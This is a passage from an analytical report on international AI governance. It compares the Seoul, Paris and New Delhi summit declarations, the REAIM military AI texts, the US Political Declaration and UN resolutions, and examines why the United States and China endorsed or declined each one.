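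China's absence from the ministerial statement is harder to explain. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), as published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, opens with the names of 27 countries and the EU. Twenty-five of those countries had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Mexico and New Zealand were new. The only countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not named in the Seoul statement are Brazil, China and Ireland, and Ireland is a member of the EU, which is named.

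The ministers went further than the Bletchley signatories on method. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop safety testing methods that work across borders. The Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) adds that the statement addressed the use of AI in developing chemical weapons. Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* notes that the ministers also promoted low-power AI chips.

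South Korean officials had said beforehand that China would skip the leaders' session but send a representative to the ministers' meeting. China does not appear to have explained in public why it then stayed off the list. It may have disliked the idea of shared thresholds, or not wanted to build on a leaders' declaration it had no part in writing. It was still willing to discuss AI, since Chinese and American officials had met in Geneva to do so a week earlier. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 others in voluntary safety commitments announced at the summit.

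### Paris, February 2025

France chaired the third summit with India and changed the event's character. The "AI Safety Summit" became the "AI Action Summit". More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, and President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to attract investment. CSIS put the total that France announced at more than €109 billion.

Governments had the text in advance. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a draft dated 7 February, three days before the summit opened, with a footnote limiting it to civil uses of AI. Apart from one sentence about existing work on AI governance, it is practically the same as the final version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

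The signatories set six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- making it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- encouraging innovation and avoiding the concentration of markets
- using AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"
- reinforcing international cooperation and coordinating governance

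The practical measures were fewer. Some countries founded a platform for "public interest" AI, which would support shared data, computing power and technical help. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They reaffirmed their commitment to a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the UN.

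China endorsed the statement. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said that China was willing to work with others on security and share its achievements in AI to build "a community with a shared future for mankind", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy (RTHK, 2025). The statement suited China because it supported the UN process, capacity building and open models, and listed the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai among the "next AI milestones". In exchange, China accepted a "human rights based" approach to AI, which did not oblige it to change anything at home.

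#### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February, three weeks after the Trump administration took office, and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four points: that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries; that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off; that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship; and that the administration would make sure AI created jobs.

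He mainly criticized European law, objecting to the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and to the EU's data protection rules, which he said burden small firms with legal costs. He argued that large companies often ask for safety rules because those rules protect them from competitors. He also warned governments against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he compared to "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China in that passage, but CSIS took him to mean it.

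Vance did ask for "international regulatory regimes" that would encourage AI instead of strangling it. Macron, by contrast, told the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward". Vance left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave her speech.

#### Why the United States and Britain declined

Washington gave no immediate reason for staying out, according to a Reuters report by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill. Heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites a Politico report that the obstacle was wording on "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. CSIS mentions reported American objections to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to diversity and the environment. PYMNTS, a business news site, cited a source close to the organisers who had expected the refusal because the administration disliked strict regulation.

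The reports that the United States objected to the wording are more convincing than the explanation based on regulation. The Paris statement contains no rules for companies, so Vance's complaints about European law do not apply to it directly. But its title included the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", and the signatories referred to gender equality and several UN initiatives. On his first day back in office, President Trump had ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and a withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. Endorsing this text three weeks later would have been hard to explain to his supporters. Still, nobody in the administration seems to have confirmed which words it objected to.

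A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States and noted that Britain had joined other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. A British source told PYMNTS that the government had wanted to change specific language but could not.

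Britain said the text did too little, while the United States reportedly objected that it included too much. Some doubted Britain's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the BBC that he found it hard to see what the government disagreed with. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas attributed the refusal partly to "strategic alignment with the US" in the university's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the decision partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

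*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, claims that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and were not on the Paris list when it came out. It is less clear whether they refused or were only slow to join, because the French presidency expected more countries to join in the hours after the event.

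### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in a developing country, and called it the AI Impact Summit. Tens of thousands of people attended. The Indian government ran the drafting and had a nearly final text more than a week before the closing days. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, lacks the list of endorsers but otherwise differs from the published declaration only in small corrections.

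The Indian organisers arranged the declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars. Each has one or two voluntary initiatives or reference documents attached to it:

| Pillar | What goes with it |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on wider access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another |
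| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of scientific institutions that pool their AI research capabilities |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient and resilient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure |

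Endorsing the declaration does not commit a government to join any of these. In most cases the signatories only "take note" of them. The declaration contains no funding, deadlines or targets, and no way of checking progress. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it had no concrete commitments. Analysts had predicted this before the summit, citing its broad subject and the vague promises made at earlier summits.

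India published the declaration late on Saturday 21 February, a day after many people had expected it (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Fortune). The wording barely changed after 10 February, so the extra day did not produce a new compromise. The organisers may have spent it collecting endorsements.

The list of endorsers published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026) includes governments that rarely appear together, among them the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and Cuba. Britain also joined. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, which had endorsed the Paris statement, are not on the embassy's list.

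#### Why Washington could join this text

The New Delhi declaration contains almost nothing that American officials had reportedly objected to a year earlier. It does not use the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "diversity", "gender", "human rights" or "governance", and it does not mention the United Nations. It discusses the environment only in terms of energy efficiency and demand for natural resources.

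The text also contained several things that American negotiators liked. The signatories promised to respect "national sovereignty", recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and asked for policies that "enable innovation". They supported the widespread adoption of AI, another American aim. Those phrases were already in the draft of 10 February, so India had found wording before the leaders met that the United States could accept.

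The wording was probably not the only reason the United States accepted India's declaration. India is a large market, and American companies used the summit to announce investments there. India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries seeking to secure semiconductor supply chains and reduce their dependence on China. Refusing the declaration in the same week would have spoiled the occasion. In Paris, by contrast, the host was a European country whose laws the administration was publicly attacking.

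China had fewer difficulties with either text. In New Delhi it lost the Paris text's support for the UN, but kept the provisions on open-source AI, access for every country and help with skills. Both governments could endorse the New Delhi text without changing any policy.

### The criticism that the summits gave up safety

Critics accuse the organisers of winning more signatures by leaving out the risks the summits were set up to discuss. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had urged countries not to endorse the Paris statement because it was vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called that summit a "missed opportunity". After New Delhi, the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but none of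 this reached the official outcome.

The texts largely support the critics. The Bletchley signatories warned of catastrophic harm. The Paris signatories praised the earlier summits for their work on safety but added little of their own beyond information integrity and transparency. The New Delhi declaration contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk". Its closest passage concerns "potential security aspects" that governments should understand better. Over the same period, AI models became far more capable. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, found the same shift from risk to economic opportunity in G7 statements.

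The French and Indian governments saw the change as widening the agenda. Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity, and his government added jobs, energy and culture to the agenda. India put the needs of developing countries first. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, still spoke of reducing risks and protecting human safety, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The organisers could also point to commitments AI companies made in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultural settings. A model that has safeguards in English but not in Hindi is a safety problem for many people in developing countries. But these commitments do not cover the dangers that worried governments in 2023.

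The organisers gained signatures partly by weakening the safety language, but much of the growth came from longer guest lists. Britain invited about 30 countries and France about 100. Safety language had not stopped the United States or China from endorsing the Bletchley Park declaration, and 26 of the 28 countries that endorsed it also appear on the New Delhi list. American policy then changed, and after January 2025 a host who wanted both powers to sign needed a text that said less about safety and much less about rights and the environment. France chose not to write such a text and the United States did not sign, while India wrote one that both countries signed.

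Having both the United States and China at the summit did not produce any action on frontier AI, although defenders of India's choice could rightly say that a summit without them cannot do much about it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan that any commitments at all from the companies were "a good sign", and that he hoped they would start a process leading to binding agreements between governments.

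### The next summit

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, though the New Delhi declaration does not mention it. Some European officials had already told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits after Paris, so that governments could concentrate on existing work, including the UN's scientific panel.

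## Declarations on military AI outside the United Nations

France limited the Paris statement to civil uses of AI. Governments discuss military uses at the separate REAIM summits. Each of the three summits so far has produced a text. The United States and China both endorsed the first, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. The United States has also promoted its own declaration.

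| Text | Date | United States | China | Endorsing states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | 57 by March 2023 |
| US Political Declaration | February 2023, revised in November | Wrote it | Not on the list | 32 on 1 November 2023, close to 60 a year later |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined | 61 |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | Declined | Declined | 35 at the close, 45 by July 2026 |

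### The Hague, February 2023

The first summit took place on 15 and 16 February 2023. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The organisers did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, and Ukraine did not attend, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

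Both the United States and China endorsed the Call to Action at the 2023 REAIM summit. According to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2023), 57 states agreed to it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. On the day, the Dutch foreign minister had put the number at more than 60 (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). Another 20 countries at the summit had not signed by then, and Courthouse News found their reasons unclear. China stayed out of the 2024 text but not the 2023 one, although a later Reuters report gives the impression that it stayed out of both (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

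The Call to Action was easy to endorse. The first 16 of its 25 points mostly record shared views (REAIM 2023). The other nine mostly invite or encourage action, such as states developing national strategies on responsible military AI and companies sharing good practice. The endorsers came closest to a promise when they wrote that they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions. They also warned, without ranking the two risks, that a state that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind militarily and that one that adopts it without enough testing may cause harm by accident.

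The Call to Action does not use the word "weapon" and contains nothing specific on autonomous weapons or nuclear arms. Reuters reported complaints from human rights experts and academics that the document ignored AI-guided drones, "slaughterbots" and the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The last complaint is slightly unfair, since the preamble lists unintended escalation among the world's concerns, but the endorsers proposed no specific measure to prevent it.

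China's representative, Jian Tan, urged governments to oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and to address military AI at the United Nations, according to Tech Newsday's *Over 60 nations agree to address concerns over AI use in warfare*. The agreed text included neither point, but China endorsed it.

### The US Political Declaration

On the last day of the same summit, the United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said the United States was open to working with any country that wanted to join.

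The United States revised the declaration before announcing the first list of endorsers in November 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce the November version with a commentary. Both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene had helped to develop the text. Its ten measures say that states should:

- make sure that their armed forces adopt the declaration's principles
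- take steps such as legal reviews so that they use AI lawfully, and consider how it could help protect civilians
- have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences, including weapons
- take active steps to minimise unintended bias
- make sure that the relevant staff exercise appropriate care
- develop systems with methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit
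- train the people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its limits and not to trust it too readily
- give each system an explicit and well-defined use
- test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and monitor those that go on learning
- have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

The endorsing states also make six commitments, including to carry out these measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. The drafters introduced these commitments with "will", a verb the State Department's own guidance tells negotiators to avoid in non-binding texts. Steene and Jenks nevertheless state that the declaration adds no obligations under international law.

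Much of the declaration was already American policy. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to one of the Pentagon's ethical principles, and they cite the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons as an example of senior oversight. They also explain that the measure on auditing does not require a state to let outsiders examine its systems. The United States therefore had to change little to endorse the declaration, while China would have had to adopt rules that a rival had based largely on its own policies.

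The revision weakened the text in places. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* quotes an earlier version, under which states should build systems that people can disengage or deactivate. The November text includes this only as an example of a suitable safeguard. Under the earlier version, endorsers should also discuss how the practices would apply to their exports of military AI, but the November text does not mention exports. It also omits the February text's call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

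Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The number reached 45 later that month, with China "notably absent", as the South China Morning Post reported. It had risen to 54 by March 2024, according to the law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and was close to 60 in October 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

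The endorsing states held their first full meeting in March 2024 and planned three working groups, with the United States, Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain sharing the chairs. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, reports that this was the only such meeting the Biden administration managed to hold, and that the change of administration in early 2025 paused all efforts to advance the declaration. The Trump administration has, however, told the Pentagon to keep refining its own frameworks for responsible AI, so the American rules behind the declaration may continue even if the diplomatic effort does not.

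### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea held the second REAIM summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. More than 90 states attended the ministerial meeting, and 61 supported its outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs report *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The United States endorsed the document. China was one of roughly 30 countries that sent a government representative but did not endorse it, according to Lee's Reuters report *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

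The Blueprint, published in full as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is more specific than the Call to Action. Its endorsers said that AI-enabled weapons, systems that support combat decisions, and AI in cyber, electronic and information operations deserve the most attention. They recognised the risks of an arms race and of a lower threshold for conflict. They agreed that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that human involvement should include measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". But they wrote that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, so no endorser agreed to slow its programmes.

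The Blueprint's paragraph on nuclear weapons has its strongest wording. The endorsers called it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about their use. This covers more than the final order to fire, since "informing" a decision could include early warning and the analysis that reaches a president. The endorsers asked only for human involvement in those steps and did not rule out AI. Biden and Xi agreed two months later that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so that principle probably did not stop China from endorsing the Blueprint, though the broader wording might have.

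#### China's explanation

China does not seem to have said why it declined. Asked about the summit the next day, the spokesperson Mao Ning said the Chinese delegation had presented five principles, which other parties had "well recognized". The principles were prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024). Fox News (2024) noted that Mao gave no reason for the refusal. The state-run Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that foreign media had "hyped" China's position, but did not deny the refusal.

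Two passages in the Blueprint would have been awkward for Beijing and may explain why it did not endorse the document, though China cited neither. The first supports "robust control and security measures" to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. American officials could have quoted this in defence of their chip export controls, even though the same paragraph protects access to AI for non-military purposes. The second acknowledges the US Political Declaration alongside the UN's work.

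Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) told Lee that going "too fast, too soon" risked putting many countries off. The more detailed Seoul text had slightly more endorsers than the Hague text, but China, which had endorsed the Hague text, did not endorse it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the organisers had to accept that "we will never have the whole world on board".

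### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit on 4 and 5 February 2026. The organisers had planned it for the second half of 2025, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 had endorsed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, by the end of the summit. The total rose to 40 by 26 February and to 45 by July. Pathways to Action was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

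*A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine. Three of them, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. The list is mostly European, with 31 members of the Council of Europe and only four African states.

#### The recommendations

Spain wanted to turn the principles of the earlier summits into practical steps. Waldersee counted 20 principles in the result, but the text that REAIM published has 21 recommendations after its seven opening paragraphs:

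| Subject | Number | What the endorsers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Law and general practice | 5 | Comply with international law; plan for responsible use from the start; keep states and individuals accountable; improve ways of checking that systems are reliable and secure; use AI to support human judgement and not to replace it |
| National measures | 9 | Train staff and involve them in development; assess risks before deployment; test systems; review new weapons for legality; protect data; keep audit trails; write accountability into military procedures; set clear chains of command; name an official to coordinate the work |
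| International measures | 3 | Develop a shared understanding of what military AI does; build confidence through voluntary exchanges, visits and crisis communication; help developing countries build capacity |
| Industry, academia and civil society | 4 | Support joint research; tell companies about the REAIM principles; invite them to address problems in how people and machines interact; ask future hosts to strengthen links with industry |

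A defence ministry could turn many of these recommendations into orders. An auditor can check whether an audit trail exists much more easily than whether an army has been "responsible". The endorsers also named newer risks, including loss of control and the possibility that "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)" could outpace methods of checking systems.

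Pathways to Action, however, is weaker than the Blueprint on the use of force. It does not mention nuclear weapons, and it replaces "human judgement and control over the use of force" with human involvement that is "appropriate" to the circumstances. By RSIS's count, it also omits three of the five core recommendations made in September 2025 by the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body set up after the first summit. The three are a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

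RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That explains why they would reject a binding agreement, but not why the non-binding sentence from Seoul also disappeared, since the United States had accepted it in 2024.

#### Why the two powers stayed out

The United States does not appear to have given a reason. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, published on the eve of the meeting by Just Security, an American law and policy site, had said that the United States would not actively drive the discussions as it had before. Horowitz and Kahn wrote afterwards in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both countries seemed "increasingly detached" from the REAIM dialogue, at least for the moment.

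The Trump administration's refusal to endorse the A Coruña text fits its dislike of global governance and its wish to adopt military AI quickly. But it endorsed the New Delhi declaration that same month. Unlike that declaration, the A Coruña text gives armed forces specific procedures to follow. It also refers to human rights law and to several UN initiatives, much as the Paris statement did.

China's official account contains no reason for declining to join either. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation and spoke about "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to the ministry's readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

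Geopolitechs also summarises a commentary by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, who argues that China objected to vague phrases such as "responsible use" and feared that the framework would preserve Western dominance while China was still catching up in military AI. These objections are in tension, because a vague text leaves more room to catch up than a precise one. Jin says that the United States refused to protect its lead and because it prefers to make rules within small groups of allies. The last claim is hard to reconcile with recent events, since many American allies endorsed the A Coruña text and the United States had already stopped work on a declaration it had written with allies.

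#### Strain between Washington and its allies

Several attendees told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about the relationship's future, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions European fears that the United States might annex Greenland, as well as disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. A government that depends on American protection might not want to join a text that Washington had just declined.

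The list of endorsers gives this explanation some support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are the only EU members missing from it, and the first four rely heavily on American forces to deter Russia. But Finland, Norway and Romania also worry about Russia, and all three endorsed.

Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, told Waldersee that another reason was some governments' discomfort with more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Delay also played a part, as ten countries joined after the summit closed, but the total in July was still 16 lower than in Seoul.

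### China's "human-centred" military AI

China has explained its own position on military AI more fully than its refusals. In a submission to the UN in April 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), it called this position a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI". Other translations have "human-centred". The submission expands on the five principles that Mao had listed:

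- *Prudence and responsibility.* Countries, and major powers above all, should not seek absolute military advantage through AI or undermine the legitimate security of others.
- *A people-centred approach.* Humans bear final responsibility, and "relevant weapon systems must be under human control".
- *AI for good.* Military AI should help to keep the peace, comply with humanitarian law and reduce collateral casualties.
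- *Agile governance.* Governments should assess risks early, train personnel and manage systems according to their level of risk, without holding back innovation.
- *Multilateralism.* The UN should play its part, and rules should rest on broad participation.

Chinese officials have repeated these points with little change. Shen Jian, the disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Officials also use the idea to criticise the United States. When a reporter asked in March 2026 about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin replied that humans must keep "primacy" in military AI to avoid a "technological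 runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

Much of this is compatible with the texts China declined. The REAIM endorsers also want human responsibility, risk assessment and compliance with humanitarian law, and in Seoul they called for AI that is "ethical and human-centric". On weapons, China's wording is stricter than Pathways to Action, which calls only for "appropriate" human involvement. But the Chinese submission does not define "relevant" or "human control". Human control could mean that a soldier approves each attack, or only that a soldier can switch the weapon off.

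The larger difference is over the balance of power. The REAIM texts do not include the demand, aimed mainly at the United States, that major powers stop pursuing absolute military advantage. China has not offered to stop developing military AI. Li said in A Coruña that China would continue to build AI into its forces while avoiding an arms race and keeping its policy transparent, but he proposed no way for others to verify this.

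### The prisoner's dilemma

Brekelmans told Waldersee that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits on military AI but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries pressed on. Jin used the same comparison. In a prisoner's dilemma, two sides that each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The table below applies it to the two leading AI powers. In each cell, the first number is for the United States and the second is for China. The numbers only rank the outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst.

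| | China limits its military AI | China presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits its military AI** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States presses ahead** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by pressing ahead whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China limits itself, and 2 instead of 1 if China presses ahead. China faces the same choice, so both press ahead and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had limited themselves. A promise solves the problem only if each side can check that the other is keeping it. Checking is difficult because a weapon's software is secret, easy to change and mostly invisible from outside.

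This is a good explanation of why no government has proposed binding limits at a REAIM summit, but a poor one of who endorsed Pathways to Action. The table describes a choice between limiting military AI and pressing ahead, but Pathways to Action was not binding, so a government could endorse it and still press ahead.

Suppose endorsing a text brings a government some goodwill, *g*, but exposes it to criticism, *c*, if its armed forces later ignore the text. If they will ignore it in any case, endorsing changes the government's result by *g* − *c*, whatever the other side does. The government therefore faces no dilemma and should endorse when *g* is greater than *c*.

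The record fits this simpler calculation better than it fits the dilemma. The United States and China were already military rivals when both endorsed the Call to Action in 2023. The United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 although China did not, which would be surprising under the dilemma if endorsing were a real sacrifice. By 2026 the United States had an administration that cared less about allied goodwill on this subject. Ukraine, which has strong reason to fear falling behind an enemy, endorsed both the Blueprint and Pathways to Action.

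Many of the recommendations benefit an army whether or not its enemy follows them. Testing systems and training operators, for example, makes an army less likely to hit its own troops. The dilemma applies more clearly to measures that would give up speed or secrecy, such as requiring a person to approve every strike or letting foreign inspectors examine software. The texts contain no such requirements, and endorsers need to share information on their national policies only where this is consistent with national security.

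### Whether the summits can work without the two powers

REAIM never proposed to bind anyone, so whether it produced binding constraints is the wrong test of its success. Some commentators nevertheless concluded after A Coruña that it had failed. *A Race Without Rules* (Lagona, 2026) said that the summit had set out to turn principles into binding constraints and had shown how little principles count against calculations of power. A fairer criticism is that the summits have lost support as their recommendations became more practical. RSIS treats the number of endorsements as an indicator of states' willingness to limit military AI, and considers the fall a cause for concern.

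RSIS still considers REAIM relevant. Middle powers, countries with some influence but less than the United States or China, founded the summits and can keep them going. The Netherlands and South Korea have also brought resolutions on military AI to the UN General Assembly, which passed them by large majorities. Harjani argues that the UN talks held in June 2026 have not yet produced specific areas of agreement, and that this leaves REAIM a useful role on technical questions less suited to the General Assembly, such as how to test military AI and how it affects commanders' decisions.

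UNIDIR ran regional consultations in 2025 and, with the UN human rights office, launched voluntary guidelines for companies at the summit in A Coruña (UNIDIR, 2026). Microsoft and Hitachi America were among the collaborators. The guidelines are also meant to help governments buy military AI responsibly, and middle powers have the most influence through purchasing. If the German or South Korean defence ministry refused to buy a system without test records, its American suppliers would have to produce them, regardless of which declarations the United States had endorsed.

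So far the evidence consists mainly of documents and meetings. UNIDIR has advised every summit host, so it is not a neutral judge of the summits' value, though its director, Robin Geiss, also said that REAIM had reached an "inflection point" and needed to fit in with the growing UN process. Middle powers can probably improve how their own forces test and use AI, but they can't do much about a crisis in which American and Chinese systems misread each other, one of the dangers the summits were meant to reduce.

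### The fourth summit

Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. It announced this on 19 June 2026, after months when it was unclear whether the series would continue. Kenya has co-hosted the Seoul summit, held two regional consultations and endorsed Pathways to Action. Its envoy, Philip Thigo, said the summit would "move beyond abstract conversations and focus on implementation", according to The Standard's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa*.

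Harjani advises Kenya to pursue a permanent forum with companies, more regional training, and working groups that would write guidelines on particular problems, rather than make another document the main aim. The idea of working groups comes from the stalled American declaration. If Kenya takes this advice, the United States and China may have no new text to endorse or decline in Nairobi, and their officials could join the technical work without either government having to take a public position on a declaration.

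## United Nations texts on civil AI

In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. In February 2026 they voted on opposite sides when the Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI. Until then, the Assembly had adopted its main texts on civil AI without a vote. The UN texts in this area are no more binding than the summit declarations.

### UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021

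UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, produced the first global text on AI. Its 193 members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by consensus in November 2021. China supported it. The United States was not a member at the time, because the first Trump administration had withdrawn it from UNESCO at the end of 2018, accusing the agency of bias against Israel.

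UNESCO's members agreed in the Recommendation that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" and that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. China accepted both points, although its police use cameras and facial recognition on a very large scale. The Recommendation has no enforcement mechanism, but members are expected to report periodically on how they apply it, which is more than any of the AI summits asked for.

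The Biden administration took the United States back into UNESCO in July 2023, partly because of China. John Bass, a senior State Department official, had argued that the United States could not compete with China in digital technology while outside a body that sets standards for science and education. UNESCO describes the Recommendation as applying to all its members, so it has covered the United States since the country rejoined, although no American delegation took part in adopting it.

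In July 2025 the second Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again. It objected to UNESCO's "divisive" social and cultural causes, its admission of Palestine and its attention to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 aims for 2030. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, so the United States was still a member in early December. China remains a member.

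### The two resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, resolution 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 other countries, including China, co-sponsored it. American diplomats had worked for months to gain this support. Days before the adoption, the State Department briefed ambassadors and their deputies from 90 countries, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit whose head spoke at the briefing.

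The resolution's title refers both to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the Biden administration's phrase, and to sustainable development, the main interest of most UN members. The Assembly called on governments and others not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. It also asked for poorer countries to be helped with skills, infrastructure and access. The resolution covers only non-military AI.

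China thus accepted a stronger passage on human rights than it would have written itself. In return it got a text that treated the gap between rich and poor countries as a central problem. Each delegation's drafting requests are not public. The United States also needed the votes of developing countries, so it may have offered the development passages without pressure from Beijing.

China's resolution, 78/311, on international cooperation in capacity building, followed on 1 July 2024. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role. Nate Evans, a spokesman for the US mission, said that American negotiators had worked to ensure the Chinese text advanced the approach they had set out in March. The negotiators secured references to safe, secure and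 trustworthy AI and to human rights.

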